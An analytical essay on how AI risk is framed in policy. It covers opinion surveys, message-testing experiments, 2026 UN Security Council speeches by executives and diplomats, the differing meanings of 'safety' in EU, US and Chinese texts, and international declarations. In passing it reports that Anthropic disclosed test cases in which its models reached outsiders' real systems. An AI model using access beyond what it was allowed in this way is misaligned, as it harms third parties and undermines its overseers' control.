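The review by Swoboda and colleagues shows that critics have not proved the charge of distraction, but it does not show that nobody was distracted. An order that mentions both bias and catastrophe can still lead officials to spend most of their time on one of them. The Californian veto is also weaker evidence now that the state has a law covering loss of control. The review cites steady or growing interest in AI ethics in Google searches, and continued grants to organisations that work on it. But those figures date from 2023, and the grants might have been larger without the competition. One of the review's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute.

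Evidence on the news media is thin too. Anthis and colleagues note that large-scale study of how people discuss AI "remains relatively small". Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the 2023 open letter, the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm seems to have drawn more public interest than the warnings about extinction. However, people can read about a subject without searching for it, so search data don't show how much space editors gave each topic.

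A researcher could test whether the charge holds for legislatures by comparing how committees used their hearings before and after they took evidence on extinction, and by comparing those committees with similar ones that took none. Swoboda and colleagues cite no such comparison, and neither do the critics they discuss.

### Which rules people choose

Surveys can at least show whether governments' priorities match their citizens'. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

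Each participant compared nine pairs of proposed rules, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so safety proposals came from governments, or applied internationally, about as often as innovation proposals did. If people chose safety proposals more often, it was therefore because they preferred that aim.

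People preferred proposals aimed at safety to those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56 per cent to 44. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of the pairs, where the aim couldn't affect the choice. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time. They favoured governments over firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each. The results differed by country.

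| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, by a little | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, by less than most | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
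| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The public prefers international rules in five of the seven countries, but not in the two where companies build most frontier AI, which is awkward for campaigners who want a global agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading countries may see less need for international rules because their own country is ahead. However, Americans were undecided rather than opposed, and support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI at work or in policing.

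Asking people to choose between safety and innovation may also push them towards safety, since hardly anyone is against "people's safety". Lundgren and Tallberg tried to prevent this by introducing each subject with benefits and risks of similar length and detail. But the proposals didn't mention possible downsides, such as slower growth or a rival pulling ahead.

The experiment's main limitation is that it didn't test any rhetoric. It measured the preferences of participants who had all read the same neutral introductions, so the results can't show what effect a speech about humanity or about China would have had. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but this doesn't show that frightening people would increase their support for safety rules, because the two attitudes could have a common cause, such as distrust of new technology.

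### Tests of wording

Few researchers have tested whether talk of a race, catastrophe or common humanity changes what people want governments to do. The clearest test is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of an American survey published in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. There seems to be no comparable experiment from 2025 or 2026.

All the participants first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

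- A security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning, but spoke of using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but GovAI found no clear increase in support for cooperation. Hawking's appeal to common humanity had little effect. That might be because such appeals don't work, or because participants trusted Musk more on this subject. The articles differed in both wording and speaker, so the experiment can't show which explanation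 is right.

The survey also showed that many Americans didn't think they had to choose between cooperation and military investment. People's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, and 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Those who read Musk's warning were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. A speaker who wants support for cooperation may therefore need to explain how an arms race hinders cooperation, as well as how dangerous the race is.

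Recent polls also suggest that answers depend on whether a question mentions a trade-off. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats, thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial* likewise concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The polls used different samples as well as different questions, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

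Wording can change support for regulation on other AI issues. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation, and negative ones increased it.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran the largest recent test of messages about extinction. They had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children did consistently well, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience. If so, concern about extinction is unlikely to displace concern about present harm for most people.

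Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, but their test measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone changed their mind. A message ranked last can still persuade, and a long argument may work better than a slogan. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke and answered objections at Harvard in March 2026. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range.

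Most of the audience, 61 per cent, didn't change their estimate. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised theirs and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and their audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

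A real incident may persuade people who distrust the people issuing warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

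Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other passages at the same time, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Both scripts began with present concerns such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. The firm used these to win the audience's trust before it turned to catastrophe, rather than using catastrophe to distract from them.

Participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies were government testing, incident reports, emergency off switches, tighter export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. None is an international agreement, and the export controls fit the race framing as much as the global one. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of them supported a binding international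 agreement.

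## What governments do with the shared language

Only governments can make the kind of binding international agreement that some of those participants supported. On 23 September 2026, at a UN Security Council meeting that France had called, AI executives asked governments to start work on international safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the council. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, it was the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

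Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the council had discussed AI more broadly before, at the 2023 and 2025 meetings and at one the United States convened in December 2024. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes that the council has debated AI repeatedly and issued statements.

### Six speeches

The table lists six of the speeches as news agencies reported them. The last column is inferred from each speaker's position and is not evidence of anyone's motives.

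| Speaker | Stakes | Time | "We" | Comparison | Remedy | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Losing "control of the future to AI" | A crossroads | People everywhere, not only San Francisco's labs | Rival countries that once cooperated over a new technology | Shared standards, fast incident reports | Rules that competitors must follow too |
| Amodei, Anthropic | "A risk to humanity as a whole" | One or two years, maybe less | Humanity, and Anthropic | AI's own abilities four years ago | Narrow agreements first, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons | Standards close to Anthropic's own practice |
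| Ed Miliband, Britain | Disaster for the world | Next year, when Britain leads the G20 | Governments that have to listen | None reported | One set of global standards | A leading role for Britain |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | "The worst" | Now | "The international community" | The atom, and a murderous film computer | International regulation | Standing as a host of AI diplomacy |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Benefits lost through restraint | No reason to pause | America, with its allies and partners | None reported | No new global structure | Keeping America's lead |
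| Fu Cong, China | Split standards, misuse, a wider gap between rich and poor | Soon | All humanity, above all developing countries | None reported | A UN-led framework and open models | Access to technology, and users for Chinese models |

Altman weakened the usual argument for a global agreement, which is that nobody can slow down alone. According to ABC News, he said that OpenAI was not locked in a race that would prevent it from being careful, and that it had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Amodei likewise promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required. If both companies keep their promises, they need the UN only to restrain others or to let outsiders check that the promises are kept. Amodei came closer to saying this when he added that the risks were bigger than any one company, whatever Anthropic did.

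Altman's proposals also fell short of the danger he described. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he warned AI could "concentrate power in too few hands" and said no person, company or country should be able to impose its worldview through the most powerful models. But he asked for international standards, prompt reports of accidents and secure channels for sharing them, which could make AI safer without reducing OpenAI's power.

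While appealing on behalf of humanity, Amodei said that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks. That may be true. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous abilities and publishes its risk reports, and that it had disclosed four cases that summer in which its own models reached outsiders' real systems during tests. But a company's judgment of itself is weak evidence, and the best record in an industry can still be poor. Amodei also asked governments for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control, and a company that thinks its own practice is the best already has a standard to propose.

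Amodei's request for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was the most practical proposal of the day. A treaty already bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. An agreement on AI would therefore add most if it came with a way to verify what a model can do, which Amodei also wanted. The Security Council is one of the few international bodies that can bind every state. In 2004 it used that power to require all countries to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could do something similar for AI models that help make such weapons, provided neither the United States nor China used its veto.

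Miliband took the executives' word as proof. He told the council they were saying that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". That argument is circular if their testimony is the only reason to think they are right. Yoshua Bengio was a better witness because he has no frontier model to sell and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He told the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

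Britain had sounded alarmed about AI for some time, but the remedy it proposed changed. In September 2025 the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" (Lammy, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*), but the only way forward he named was "resilience", according to the United Nations. By July 2026 the then foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was warning governments not to wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before they acted (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). In September her successor, Miliband, called for a single set of global standards, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an honest broker who could draw them up, according to NTB's *Burnham*. The break-in at Hugging Face may explain the change, as may the G20 presidency, which gave Britain an international project to lead.

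Barrot compared AI with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with the early atomic age. HAL is dangerous because it disobeys its operators, whereas an atomic bomb is dangerous even under its owner's control. Barrot then said that the international community must regulate AI now, "just as with the atom back then", which makes the earlier effort sound quicker and more successful than it was.

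*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Altman and Amodei had asked the council for neither a pause nor a new world body. Existing organisations could handle common tests and accident reports, so Kratsios could have accepted much of what the executives proposed without contradicting himself. By "we" he meant the American government, which wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. In his view of AI, other countries receive the technology but don't help to set its limits.

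Fu Cong, China's ambassador, spoke for a larger group. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said AI was the common wealth of all humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He attacked those who form exclusive "small circles" in technology and force others to take sides. He also criticised unnamed powers that seek what ABC News translated as "digital hegemony". He argued partly on grounds of safety, saying that blocs create hidden dangers for everyone if they develop incompatible systems and standards. The argument also suits China's interests, because other governments have cut it off from the best chips.

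Fu wanted countries to encourage open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. These help countries that cannot afford to build their own, and they help Chinese companies, which make the best open models, win users abroad. But Fu also wanted governments to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and open models are much harder to keep from them. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would face the same difficulty. As reported, neither speaker explained how to reconcile openness with such a ban.

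### Three meanings of "safety"

Miliband wanted AI development to be safe, Amodei promised safe releases, and Fu talked about security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examine whether governments mean the same thing by these words. They collected official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. These included the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

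They then built a network of words for each of the three governments:

1. They joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms and used a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to divide the Chinese texts into words.
2. They moved a window 15 terms wide along the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together.
3. They scored each pair by how much more often its two terms met than chance would predict.
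4. They linked the pairs that scored well, and kept some links to key terms such as "safety" because those pairs were common.

The score is called normalised pointwise mutual information. Suppose a set of texts yields 10,000 windows, with "safety" in 200 of them and "stability" in 100. By chance, the two words would appear together in 2 windows. If they appear together in 20, that is ten times as often as expected. The score is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the negative logarithm of the share of windows that contain both words, which here is log₂(10) / −log₂(0.002), or about 0.37. A score of 0 means the words appear together only as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart.

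| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |
| Second closest | Security (0.32) | Reliability (0.34) | Evaluation or testing (0.23) |
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms linked to other influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |

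Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product that an authorised organisation, called a "notified body", must certify before it goes on sale. The American texts treat AI as a system that may fail in a school, a bank or a hiring office, and whose performance engineers can improve. The Chinese texts treat it as part of the national infrastructure, which the state must keep from disturbing public order. Officials from all three could sign a statement that AI must be safe and then check for different faults. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it helps explain why international coordination fails even when governments sincerely want it.

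The evidence for the three meanings is uneven, and there is very little for the claim that American officials think of safety as robustness. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows. A word that occurs once falls inside 15 successive windows as the window moves along, so each of these words occurs only once, perhaps in the same sentence. They came top because the formula gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear near the word being studied. "Harm" appears in 147 of the 280 American windows that contain "safety", but scores only 0.18 because it is common elsewhere too.

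The European result rests on much more data, since "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows, partly because the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". "Stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts, nearly always close to *anquan*. That word means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese network was bound to mix technical faults with threats to the state. The scores imply that the American texts produced only about 2,000 windows, against about 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China.

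The documents also differ in kind. A European product law will naturally mention certificates often, while a presidential order to many departments will mention education and employment. Some of the American vocabulary also comes from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked before the study period ended. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe how officials are supposed to regulate and may not match what they do, and that the study covers only three powers over three years.

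Their broad point survives these problems, because the laws themselves show that Europe certifies products and China polices content. But they did not study any negotiations, so they can't show that different meanings caused one to fail. Rivalry explains Kratsios's refusal at least as well. They also go too far in calling it operationally impossible to align the three systems through technical adjustment, since their own advice to develop ways of translating between the systems assumes that some alignment is possible. Translation should be easiest where the thing being regulated is the same everywhere. A model that helps somebody make a pathogen is a health risk in Brussels, a harm in Washington and a threat to stability in Beijing, but all three governments could use the same test for it.

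### Declarations and what came of them

Governments can turn shared language into a declaration, an institution or a binding rule. A declaration is easy to sign, because the signatories only say what they believe or intend. An institution needs staff and money, but it keeps people working on the problem after a summit ends. A binding rule gives somebody a legal duty.

| Occasion | Declaration | Institution |
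|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU warn of possible catastrophic harm | An international scientific report; national safety institutes around the same time |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks | Plans for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries call for inclusive AI, without the US or Britain | None devoted to the safety of frontier AI |
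| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | All UN members invited to discuss AI | The dialogue itself, beside the scientific panel |
| Finland and Norway's initiative, September 2026 | 22 countries say AI must stay under human control | None reported |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies promise testing and shared alerts | None reported |

None of these occasions produced a binding rule on frontier AI.

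The Bletchley Declaration best combined strong language with wide support. China and the United States both signed a text that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called many of AI's risks "inherently international". It gained that support partly because it asked little of its signatories, who agreed to build their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate", and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. Several institutions followed, but the declaration did not create all of them. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the British safety institute a week earlier. Alarm about AI that year probably led to both the summit and the institute.

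California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like the ones companies promised in Seoul, but the idea didn't originate with those promises. The state's legislators had introduced an earlier bill with similar duties in February 2024, three months before Seoul. The voluntary frameworks may have made the later law easier to pass, since companies could hardly call a practice impossible when they already followed it.

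China, whose companies compete with America's, signed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, wanted to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Britain complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and national security. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of how a government views the danger.

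The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, gives every country a voice, and the scientific panel gives them all the same evidence, as Guterres has put it. Neither can order a government or a company to do anything. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the Dialogue's chairs, called it the UN's first platform for discussing how to govern AI. In interviews republished by Global Issues, the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told UN News that no country could deal with AI alone, and then asked whether the member states would act.

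The UN's advisers proposed both the dialogue and the panel in 2024, largely because so many countries had no part in existing initiatives. Concern about being left out may have done more to create them than warnings about catastrophe. China has meanwhile helped to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. He said it was open to all countries, but not every government will see it as an alternative to blocs, because it grew from a Chinese initiative and is based in China.

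Two days before the Security Council met, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Germany, Canada and Ireland were among them, according to NTB. The declaration drew so many signatures partly because hardly anyone opposes the principle, but governments can interpret it differently. Fu, for instance, applied it to weapons when he said that people must keep the final decision on the military use of AI. On 30 November, Burnham was still urging nations to unite behind the same principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Countries that have repeatedly endorsed human control have not yet agreed on how an inspector would verify it.

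According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each signatory to decide when the promise applies. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and outsiders can at least look for those alerts after the next accident. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

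The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American absence fits what Kratsios had said that year. China's is harder to explain. Fu had told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, so his government may object to smaller groups led by other countries. But it had signed the Bletchley and Paris statements, which also came from outside the UN. Google and Meta may have disliked the text, or feared that a joint promise would bring legal trouble after the September antitrust suit. The suit alone is a weak explanation, because the subscribers had also sued OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, and had not sued Meta.

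Campaigners wanted much more. The day after the council met, Aguirre (2026) wrote in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, that every country must immediately license AI companies, hold them and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous kinds of research, and bar companies that break safety rules from its market. Aguirre was responding to a week of speeches about global cooperation, but a legislature can take each of these steps by itself.

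### A framework within a year

On 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework within a year, the most ambitious official proposal of the autumn. The next day he told the Security Council what the framework should contain, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Countries would agree on baselines for frontier AI, ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards needed against them. They would also work towards a multilateral framework for managing risk, with "credible and independent oversight".

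This request goes well beyond the Paris Call because it includes independent verification, but the Secretary-General has no power to make governments agree. He had already given his farewell address to world leaders in September, and his term ends on 31 December, so a successor with different priorities will be in office when the deadline arrives. A missed deadline would not by itself show that a framework is impossible, since the reason might be American opposition, Chinese suspicion of inspectors, a slow start under new leadership or a timetable that was never realistic.

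Guterres used a more encouraging comparison than Barrot's. He said people came to trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because societies held their makers to account. In those industries, national authorities license the makers and punish them for breaches, while international bodies set standards or inspect. Applied to AI, the comparison supports strong domestic regulators at least as much as a new world agency. Guterres did call plainly for a binding treaty, but it was on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. He asked states to begin negotiating it urgently.

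Fu told the same council meeting that governments should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", raising technological barriers and stirring up confrontation between blocs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In the language of securitisation, he was asking other governments to return AI trade to ordinary politics. Yet in the Chinese policy texts that Guo and Zhang examined, *anquan* is the best-connected term. China's government treats AI as a security matter at home and objects when Americans treat Chinese AI as one. These positions are consistent only if other governments exaggerate their security concerns and China does not, which Fu would have to show.

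### What Washington said in 2026

The American government opposed global rules all year. In Delhi in February, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, the day before Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He promised to keep America's lead over China and everyone else, and said he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

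Trump's statements about the danger were less consistent. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax" but also announced that he would form an "AI Force", as ABC News reported. He put the director of national intelligence in charge of it, which is hard to reconcile with calling the fears a hoax. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

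Trump therefore moved somewhat closer to the campaigners' view of the stakes but hardly any closer to their remedy. His advisers may have persuaded him, or he may have been responding to voters around the midterm elections of 3 November. The break-in at Hugging Face does not explain the change by itself, since OpenAI had disclosed it in July and he was still talking about a hoax in September. There are too few remarks to rule out that he was simply speaking to different audiences.

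America's lead in AI may be a necessary part of the explanation for its opposition to global rules, because a leader has the most to lose from them. But the lead can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was also ahead in 2023, when President Biden's government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in December 2024, when it convened the Security Council's second meeting on AI. The other part has to be the change of administration, with the new one's dislike of regulation and of international bodies. Another election could therefore change the American position without any change in the technology.

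A government that opposes global governance can still make narrower agreements. In the week of the Security Council meeting, Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit. Before the visit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Borenstein and Peltz report. This would be a modest arrangement between two rivals that didn't appeal to humanity or include the other 191 UN members. Unlike the Paris Call, it would cover the two countries that build most frontier AI.
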